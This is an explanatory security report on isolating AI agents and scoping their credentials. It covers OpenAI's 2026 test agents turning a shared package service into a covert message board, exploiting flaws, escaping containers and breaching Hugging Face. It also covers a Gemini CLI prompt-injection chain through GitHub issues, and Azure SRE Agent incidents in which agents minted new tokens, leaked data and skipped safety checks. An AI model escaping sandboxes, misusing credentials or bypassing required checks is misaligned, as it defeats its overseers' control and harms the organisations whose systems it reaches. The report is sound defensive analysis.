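Docker Sandboxes give each agent its own Docker daemon inside its virtual machine, so the agent can create containers without any connection to the host's daemon. This is a good design for agents that have to build and test containers, though Docker has a commercial interest in recommending it. The virtual machine uses more resources than a process sandbox, and local MCP servers still run on the host with the host's permissions.

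### Recording which files the agent wrote

Pillar recommends recording each file's origin so that a security team can tell whether it came from the user, the repository or the agent. Its product records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it and whether that program then ran something. Cohen and colleagues point out that this sequence occurred in all their escapes, and that a monitor could have recorded it without knowing beforehand which settings were dangerous.

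The same sequence is also normal in software development, where an agent writes a program and the developer runs it to see whether it works. A monitor that raised an alarm each time would soon become a nuisance. To tell an attack from an ordinary test, the monitor needs further rules about the kind of file, the program that read it or what happened next.

Monitoring may also come too late. Cohen and colleagues say a local process can pick up a new file within microseconds, which leaves no time for a person to react. An automatic block could keep the program from starting, but a mistaken block would interrupt the developer's work. A log alone is still useful in an investigation, especially when the program starts several hours after the agent writes the file.

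A record of whether an agent wrote a file has to stay with the file when it is copied, and the agent must not be able to change that record. Git copies a project's contents between computers, but not the labels that a local security program has attached. A company that wants to know whether an agent wrote a build file will also need to keep the record in its code-review or deployment system.

Codex can send records of tool calls and approvals to a company's monitoring system, but this is off by default. These records cover only Codex's own activity, so a security team would need other records to learn that an editor had later run a file the agent wrote.

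### Reviewing changes before other programs read them

Review works best if nothing outside the sandbox reads the agent's files until the developer has checked them. Docker Sandboxes lets the user choose between two ways of sharing a project:

- **Direct mount.** The agent edits the real project folder. Changes appear on the host immediately, so an editor extension may load a file before the developer has looked at it.
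- **Private clone.** The agent can read the original repository but makes its changes in a separate copy inside the virtual machine. The developer can inspect them before bringing them into the host's project.

A private clone also keeps some hidden changes from reaching the developer. When the developer fetches commits from it, Git doesn't transfer the clone's hooks, local settings, or files outside version control, such as most Python virtual environments. An altered hook or interpreter therefore stays in the clone unless someone copies the whole folder.

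With a direct mount, the usual list of source changes can give false reassurance. Docker warns that the list omits hooks because they are in Git's metadata folder, and projects commonly exclude virtual environments from it too. A developer would have to inspect both separately, and a program on the host might already have run them by then.

Because the agent works on a clone, a developer who wants to watch a web page change as the agent edits it has to run the page inside the virtual machine or transfer each new version. The agent also doesn't automatically receive changes the developer makes on the host. These extra steps may be acceptable for a long task but irritating when a person and an agent are working on the same file.

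Docker Sandboxes can also give several agents a shared folder of skills, which may contain instructions and scripts. If one agent can write to the folder, another may later follow the instructions or run the scripts it left there. Docker treats sandboxes that share the folder as part of one trust boundary, even though each has its own virtual machine.

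## OpenAI's research environment, where many workloads shared one credential

In 2026, each training or evaluation run in OpenAI's research environment had its own container, but many runs used the same credential for an internal package service, and agents in separate runs exchanged notes through that service. Sandboxes with a shared skills folder have the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

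In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. From 8 July, agents in these tests reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August also describes earlier events, some of which did not require exploiting a flaw.

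### One container per run, one package service for all

Each agent's container had tools such as a shell, Python and a browser. OpenAI controlled network access separately, and the rules varied between workloads. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a controlled cache.

Many agents also had to install software packages. OpenAI didn't want the containers to contact public package registries directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which downloaded packages from the internet and stored them for the containers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" because its only network access was for installing packages through this service.

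Many runs shared an Artifactory credential by design, so Artifactory received requests from many containers under one account. Similarly, the kernel on an OpenClaw server receives every user's requests under the gateway's account.

### How separate runs came to share a message board

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

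Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own, until Artifactory became a message board. They did this with the shared credentials and, according to OpenAI, "without exploiting a vulnerability". The account had permission to read and write files, and Artifactory enforced those permissions correctly.

A simple condition describes the problem. Let W(i) be the set of places outside its container where run i can write, and let R(j) be the set of places where run j can read. Run i can pass data to run j whenever

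W(i) ∩ R(j) ≠ ∅.

This condition doesn't depend on how strong the container is. If all runs use one credential k, they can all write to the same places, W(k), and read from the same places, R(k). A single place in both sets therefore connects every run to every other, which makes n(n − 1)/2 connected pairs among n runs.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a member of Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated used the main message board in July, so about 720,000 pairs of agents could exchange data.

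The store also connected runs that took place at different times, because a note in Artifactory stays until someone deletes it, even if the container and its files are gone. JFrog warned in an August update to its blog post *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that even a leftover upload credential can give agents "an effective shared memory space".

### What separate credentials would have changed

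If OpenAI had given each run its own credential but kept the same permissions, the notes would still have worked, because W(i) and R(j) would still have overlapped.

Separate credentials would still have let OpenAI trace each note to a run and revoke only that run's access, the same benefits that separate Windows accounts provide.

Each credential also needs its own permissions to keep the runs separate. The service could give each run an upload area that no other run can read, and let all runs read a common set of packages.

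Another remedy is to remove write permission, since installing a package shouldn't require an upload. But a package cache can change even when a client only reads from it, because the service stores what it fetches. METR reports that before agents began to communicate deliberately, they could notice when agents in other sandboxes installed packages. Lampson warned in 1973 that a confined program could signal through side effects like these. A collection of packages that requests can't alter would close this channel, but someone would have to prepare the collection in advance.

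### Why the board returned after the credential was gone

On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access with the shared credential. By 4 July, their activity had overloaded the service and made it unavailable. Over the next two days, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It also rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board.

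The tests resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent created folders in Artifactory through requests without a credential. Agents put their messages in the folder names. METR says this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages and that, as it understands the product, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

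The runs no longer shared a named account, but they all had anonymous access to the service. For isolation, this is still a shared identity, and it is broader than the account because every program that can reach the service has it.

The package service created a second problem because it had its own internet access. Like a local daemon, it acted under its own identity on behalf of the programs that called it. Agents exploited flaws to make it a confused deputy that sent requests to places their containers couldn't reach. Private upload areas would have stopped runs from reading each other's notes but wouldn't have prevented these requests.

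Other runs also depended on data the service stored, including the images used to start new containers. From 9 July, an agent exploited another flaw to replace one of these images while keeping its trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that another run used the replacement. If one had, the agent's code would have run in that run's container, much as code in a poisoned project file runs in a developer's editor.

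On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material for Artifactory's signing key that earlier agents had left in a part of the store anyone could read. A service uses its signing key to certify the identities in the tokens it issues, so anyone who holds the key can create new identities. These agents used it to make themselves an administrator token. The service has to replace the key to fix this, because if it only revokes individual accounts, the holder can issue another token.

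### Other identities that allowed too much

The same mistake occurred on a smaller scale in training, in a single tool. An agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, which the site's interface didn't allow. The agent's browser ran with root privileges, so the agent used them to change the time.

The consequences were greater in OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July, agents used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The cloud credentials' permissions determined how many secrets the agents could read. More than an hour later, agents escaped from an Artifactory container through a known Linux flaw and gained root access to the host machine. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the attack on Hugging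 Face.

At Hugging Face, agents first used flaws to run code on the company's production servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists three techniques they then used to move through its systems, all of which relied on credentials or forged tokens instead of further flaws. One credential, for a tool that manages access to server clusters, let an agent list about 54 destinations and inventory a cluster with the equivalent of an administrator's view.

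Credentials also showed that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### A node credential that the cluster limited

Hugging Face ran its servers with Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across a cluster of machines. Each machine is called a node, and Kubernetes groups the containers on it into pods. It stores passwords and keys as objects called Secrets.

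One agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials for the worker's node. Kubernetes accepted them as genuine and let the agent read information about that node and its pod. The cluster denied the agent's requests for broader listings and for Secrets.

OpenAI doesn't say which control was responsible. Kubernetes has a standard rule that produces this kind of limit, which Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* describes. A node's credential may read a Secret only if a pod assigned to that node uses it. If P(n) is the set of pods on node n, and S(p) is the set of Secrets that pod p uses, the credential can read at most

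⋃ S(p), over all p in P(n).

Suppose a cluster has 100 nodes with ten pods each, and every pod has its own Secret. Under this rule, a stolen node credential exposes 10 of the 1,000 Secrets, while a credential that can read Secrets anywhere in the cluster exposes all of them.

Kubernetes applies this rule only if the caller belongs to a special group for nodes and has a username that contains the node's exact name. If an administrator gives all nodes the same generic username, Kubernetes can't determine which pods belong to the caller, so the rule doesn't authorize the request. The cluster then has to rely on some other permission, which may be broader. OpenAI's shared package credential had the same problem because it didn't identify the run using it.

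The refusal kept that agent from getting further with that credential, but it didn't stop the attack. According to noze, an agent also used node credentials to request new tokens for service accounts, which are identities for programs in the cluster. A narrow identity limits the damage only if its holder can't exchange it for a broader one. Other agents reached Secrets through production access that allowed it. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one pod to administrator or machine-level access in several clusters.

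Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that, after the incident, the company replaced the affected credentials and tightened its admission controls, which decide what may start in a cluster. Replacing the credentials makes the stolen ones useless, and tighter admission controls can limit what a future thief does with a valid one.

### Why the missing safeguards matter

The models in the July tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the production system prompts and the automatic review of risky tool calls.

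The tasks and the main model were unusual too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the activity to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tested on. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they are a good reason not to assume an ordinary coding agent would behave as the agents did in July.

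However, the first notes on the message board came from training tasks about a missing file, not from hacking tests. Those runs weren't ordinary deployments either, but they show that an agent can start using a shared store this way without a hacking task.

A shared identity also makes rare misbehaviour more important. Suppose that safeguards reduce the chance that a run misuses a shared service from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. If 1,200 runs behave independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is still

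1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The other 1,199 runs could carry on unaffected if each had its own identity and storage, but with one shared store, they could all read whatever that run left there.

### Which changes dealt with the shared identity

After connecting its agents to the attack on 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a small virtual machine. At first it also denied all their outbound traffic. It blocked access to Artifactory and then removed the service from the environment completely. Together with the earlier removal of the credential, these changes addressed different problems:

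| Change | Effect on the shared identity | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared credential | Ended the common account, but left anonymous access | Closed one route to administrator access |
| Requiring small virtual machines | None | Made it harder for a run to take over the machine beneath it |
| Denying outbound traffic | Kept runs from using any credential over the network | Blocked the internet and internal services |
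| Removing the package service | Removed the store that runs had in common | Removed a service that could reach the internet for them |

The virtual machines alone would not have contained the agents. On 9 July, two agents had already gained root access in the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It reached the internet instead through the package service, which it was allowed to contact.

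*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) attributes the incident to an ordinary design failure, in that every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. This fairly describes the message board in May, which depended only on permissions OpenAI had granted. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape. Those flaws explain the escape, but a package service without internet access would have been much less useful to the agents that exploited them.

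OpenAI's longer-term plan deals more with networks and machines than with identities. It requires virtual machines for high-risk code and two independent layers of network control. Under the plan, OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that runs can still reach. High-risk workloads may still use a cache of internet content if they need one. If runs share a cache, OpenAI has to prevent one run from leaving anything there for another to read, whatever credentials they use.

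By October, OpenAI had moved towards offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The findings included escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks, which can happen without an internet connection.

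## Cloud agents and the identities lent to them

OpenAI's runs shared a credential for one package service. Many cloud agents have a broader identity, which the cloud provider accepts for databases, servers and deployment tools. One of them, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, does the work of a site reliability engineer (SRE). It investigates faults in a company's cloud systems and can repair some of them. It runs code that its model has written and has access to production, the systems that customers depend on. After a year of operating it, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explained in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) why the company had rebuilt it to keep credentials out of the agent's reach.

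### How a cloud identity differs from an account

An operating-system account belongs to one computer, and a process can't lend its user ID to a program on another. In the cloud, a program usually proves its identity with a token, a piece of signed data that it sends with each request. The receiving service checks the signature and the expiry time, then looks up what the identity named in the token may do. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires.

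The cloud provider assigns the identity to the environment where a program runs, such as a virtual machine, a container or a build job (an automatic run that tests or processes a project). Programs there can request a token from a local service or read one from a file. The main advantage of this "workload identity" is that nobody has to store a long-lived key with the program. Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart (2025) replaced stored keys with short-lived tokens in this way in an enterprise-scale Kubernetes system.

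Every process on a machine or in a container may be able to obtain the same cloud identity token, even if the processes run under different accounts. On a cloud server, a dedicated Linux account keeps an agent out of other users' private files, but the agent can still obtain the server's cloud identity if it can reach the server's metadata service. To prevent this, the administrator has to block the agent's access to that service or move the agent to a machine or container with its own identity.

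*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and rated ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements. Workload identity systems scored well for tracing an action to its source. They got no credit for recording what a person had delegated, because their tokens identify the running program and not the user or the task.

### One token from issue to use

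GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for build jobs, can run Google's Gemini CLI. A job that needs Google Cloud gets access in four steps:

1. GitHub signs a token for the job. According to Google, the token states facts such as the repository and the workflow, which is the file that defines the job.
2. The job sends this token to Google Cloud, which checks the signature against GitHub's published keys. Google Cloud also compares the stated facts with a condition set by the administrator, for example that the repository must be the company's own.
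3. Google Cloud returns a short-lived token. As Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* explains, the job can use it to act as a service account in Google Cloud.
4. The job calls a Google service as that account. The service allows whatever the account's roles allow, a role being a bundle of permissions.

The administrator therefore sets the scope through the condition, which determines which jobs can obtain a token, and the roles, which determine what those jobs can do with it. A guide on Google Cloud's security forum recommends a custom role with only the permissions the job needs. Neither setting depends on the agent's tool list, and the token doesn't show whether it was requested by the job's own script or by a command that the agent ran because of an injected instruction.

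Google discourages API keys for this purpose, partly because a stolen key can have broad permissions. A short-lived token gives a thief less time, but if the service account has broad roles, the thief can do just as much until the token expires.

### A bug report that could reach a cloud project

Gemini CLI's developers used the agent to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, showed how text in an issue could lead to control of a Google Cloud project. (WIF stands for workload identity federation, the exchange of tokens between GitHub and Google.)

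The workflow was supposed to limit the agent to reading files and printing text, but it used an old name for this setting that the current version of Gemini CLI no longer read. Because automatic approval was on, Gemini CLI allowed every tool. A safer program would not start when it doesn't recognise part of a security policy.

The list would have made it harder to steal a token if Gemini CLI had applied it. When Lisichkin tried to extract one with only the two permitted tools, the model reproduced about 900 of the token's more than 3,000 characters. Once the agent could run any command, it no longer had to copy the token out as text.

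The build job held the identity of a service account that Google's setup script had created for Gemini CLI. The script had also given this account a role that let it create tokens for every other service account in the project. Let D(s) be the actions that the roles of account s allow directly. Let I(s) be the set containing s and every account whose token s can obtain, whether directly or through other accounts. A program with the token for s can then perform every action in

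⋃ D(t), over all t in I(s).

Here I(s) contained all the service accounts in the project, including a default account with the Editor role, which allows changes to most of a project's resources. Such a grant can also grow unnoticed, because if an administrator later gives one of 20 service accounts a powerful role for an unrelated task, the issue-sorting job gains that power too, without any change to its settings.

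Lisichkin tested the full attack in a copy of the workflow, with a system prompt that made the agent more willing to run commands. The test therefore doesn't show how often Google's own agent would have followed the instruction. But a member of Google's vulnerability reward programme confirmed that the account in Google's project had the excessive role.

Pillar reported the problem on 11 June 2026, and Google had made its first changes by 17 June. Google tightened the limits on tools, hid the credential file from the agent, and changed the script so that the account could create tokens only for itself. The limit on tokens matters most because it still applies if someone finds another way to run code in the job.

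Google also said it had created the project only for this automation, which should have kept an attacker away from its other systems. Organisations that followed Google's setup instructions may have run the script in projects that held more of value. Correcting the script doesn't by itself remove a role that an earlier version granted, so these organisations have to check their own projects.

Build jobs often have more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows.

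### Four incidents without an attacker

Azure SRE Agent got into trouble without any hostile text. In its first design, the harness, the model's code, the tools and the credentials were all on one machine. Microsoft describes four incidents:

- During an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk.
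- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for images. It sent the image, which was test data, to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- The agent came across a credential in a customer's repository. It copied the credential into its report and also stored it in its long-term memory, adding a reminder that it must not be used.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

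Short-lived credentials help little if the agent can get new ones, as the first incident shows. A list of approved commands would not have helped much either, since reading files, sending web requests and saving notes are ordinary work for this agent.

Microsoft gives no figures for the agent's year in production, such as how many tasks it completed or how often a control stopped it. The case for the new design therefore relies on these incidents and the reasoning behind each change.

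In the new design, the harness runs in a trusted environment, while the tools and the code the model writes run in a small virtual machine, called a microVM, that is separate for each agent. The agent can install packages and start any process inside its microVM, but it can't reach the harness's files or the platform's secrets. A network boundary outside the microVM blocks all unapproved destinations.

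Customers should check that last control, because Microsoft's documentation listed unrestricted network access as the default in June 2026, two months before the article. It recommended a virtual network for production and unrestricted access only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data.

### Credentials that the sandbox can use but not hold

Tools in the microVM still have to log in to GitHub, Azure and other services. If Microsoft put the credentials in the microVM, every script and package there could read them. An egress allowlist wouldn't solve this, because it has to let the agent reach GitHub, where a thief could use a stolen GitHub credential.

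Microsoft's answer is to give the tools a handle, a string that has no value outside the system. Suppose the agent needs to push a fix to one branch of a repository. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle. It sends the request with the handle, and the request has to leave through a proxy outside the microVM. The proxy applies a fixed rule:

allow = (tool call still active) and (destination matches) and (operation matches) and (handle unused).

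If all four conditions hold, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request. The real credential never enters the microVM, so the agent can't print it, save it or send it elsewhere.

Claude Code's proxy can make a similar replacement for approved hosts, but Microsoft's handle covers only one call and one operation. In this respect it resembles Hardy's capabilities. A program that copies the handle can't use it on another repository, or at all after the first request.

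The proxy is a valuable target because it can obtain credentials for every service the agent uses. As with OpenAI's package service, a flaw in the proxy could let code in the sandbox use its access. Microsoft also doesn't say whether the proxy rejects a request that carries an attacker's own credential to an approved destination. Files could leave Claude Cowork because such requests weren't rejected.

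Handles don't cover secrets that a tool returns as data, such as a password in a log file. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model. It would have prevented the incident with the customer's credential if it had recognised the credential as a secret.

### Who approves a change to production

An agent with a valid credential can still do the wrong thing, as in the shutdown incident. The shutdown went through a route that the approval policy didn't cover. Microsoft says the agent can currently read without approval, needs a person's approval before it changes anything, and can't delete anything.

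According to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*, an agent starts with read-only permission, but an administrator can raise it to a level that lets the agent carry out approved actions directly. Microsoft's documentation on repairs also describes a choice between waiting for approval and carrying out the fix.

Approval settings can't give the agent more authority than its cloud identity has. For example, Microsoft explains that choosing "Write" for a connection to Google Cloud doesn't add any permissions there. The agent's roles in Google Cloud still limit it if someone sets the approvals too loosely.

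Microsoft is building a separate guard so that more changes can run unattended. It will rate each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Restarting a test machine that has clearly stopped responding could go ahead, while an action on a critical system, or one with missing evidence, would wait for a person. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

Some of these decisions don't need a rating. In the shutdown incident, a fixed rule outside the agent could have required the results of all five checks before releasing the credential. The guard is more useful when the evidence is present but hard to interpret, though it can also be wrong in those cases.

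### Whose authority the agent should use

Azure SRE Agent serves people with different rights. If it used one identity for everyone, a person could get it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, like the technician who could obtain the payroll file through OpenClaw. Microsoft therefore sets up the environment according to the caller's role before the model starts. The role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available. If P(i) is the set of actions person i is entitled to, and E is what the environment permits, the agent can do no more for that person than

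P(i) ∩ E.

This rule needs a caller. When an alarm starts an investigation at night, nobody is in the chat, and the agent needs authority from somewhere else. There are three main options:

| Source of authority | What the service's log shows | What an injected instruction can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's identity | The user, but often not that an agent acted | Everything the user's token allows |
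| The agent's own identity | The agent, but not for whom it acted | Everything granted to the agent for any user or task |
| A short-lived grant for one task | The agent and the task, if the grant records both | What the grant covers, until it expires |

Having the agent act as the user is the easiest option to set up because services already let people delegate access. NIST, the US standards institute, says these patterns can support many uses of agents. The agent can't exceed the user's rights, but it usually gets far more of them than it needs. In an example by Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding agent to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository the user can access. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. Newer tokens can be narrower, but Surapani and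 colleagues point out that a typical permission to send email still doesn't restrict the recipients or the purpose.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues for giving each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to a signature of its current code and model. Services would check the identity again at every critical operation, so an administrator could isolate an agent that someone had altered. The logs would also show which agent had acted. Agent accounts bring these benefits to Windows, and the proposal would extend them to services on other machines.

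*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform in which each agent instance serves one user and one task and receives its own certificate when it starts. Internal services reject its connections unless a policy allows them. By default, Agyn stops the instance and deletes its network identity after five minutes of inactivity.

Agyn also divides each instance into containers with separate files and processes. Passwords and keys go only into the container that needs them, usually one that runs an MCP server, and never into the one that runs the model's loop. The agent can't read them, but it can still use them through the MCP server. The workspace survives a restart, so changes to files carry over to the next session. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but report no attacks on it.

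Giving an agent its own identity doesn't determine whose permission applies, so an agent that serves a whole company can have the same problem as a shared OpenClaw gateway. Agyn reduces this problem by tying each instance to one user, and Microsoft reduces it by building the environment around the caller.

### Grants that last for one task

Surapani and colleagues recommend issuing authority only when an action requires it. The agent must therefore prove its identity before it has a credential for the task, so they separate identification from authorization. A workload identity shows which program is making the request but gives no access to the task's data. An issuer grants access only after checking the user, the policy and the requested action. The three options in the table can work together in such a system, because the agent has its own identity, acts within a user's rights and receives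 a grant for each task.

Parkinson and colleagues add a budget for borrowing authority. An agent starts with little authority and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires and uses some of the budget, which refills over time. The agent sees in advance how much of the budget each choice would use, which should encourage it to pick a less powerful tool. In a study they cite, 6 of 11 agents without such a signal chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases.

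The cost per minute depends on the power of what the agent holds and on how close it is to a forbidden combination:

cost = s × (sum of the weights), with s = 1/(1 − φ).

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. φ is the share of these three properties that the session already has.

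Suppose an agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and now has to fix a build in a public repository. The agent has one of the three properties, so φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5, and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the repository adds an outside channel, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six, it uses 93 units, including a small addition for the repeated request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

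In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent can open eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ban on the forbidden combination blocks publication regardless of how much budget remains. The ban still applies after the agent gives up its access, because the private code remains in the model's context.

Both examples are simulations with invented settings, and Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as an untested proposal. Agents may ignore the costs, or save budget by leaving a task unfinished. The ban is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But it will block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception.

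The scheme works only if the issuer controls every way the agent can act. A forgotten key in a tool's container, or a metadata service that any process can query, gives the agent authority the issuer hasn't accounted for. Lending an identity for a short time limits how long the agent has access, but not the harm it can do, since a program can copy a secret in seconds.

Surapani and colleagues also point out that an agent can make many requests that are each allowed and combine the results into something the user never meant to permit. None of the mechanisms they review can limit the combined result based on the original task.

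### What official guidance recommends

NIST began its work on this subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The agency asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, whether to tie that identity to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A project to demonstrate working solutions was still at the planning stage in November.

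In August, NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, "bound to and by the identity of the user or system operating the agent". This rules out agents that borrow a person's login and agents whose actions can't be traced to a person or organisation. The statement doesn't specify how long the identity should last. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series with principles for building such systems.

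Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting agentic AI on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026) named privilege escalation, unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability among the risks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* lists layered defences, strong governance and authentication of agents among the recommendations. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, puts least privilege and traceable identity first among its ten principles for managing agents.

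In September, NIST (2026) completed more detailed guidelines on protecting the tokens themselves from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers should secure the issuing, checking and revocation of tokens. Such measures make theft and forgery harder, but they would not have corrected the main fault in the Gemini CLI project. A token that Google Cloud had issued and checked correctly would still have let a job that read public bug reports act as any service account in the project.
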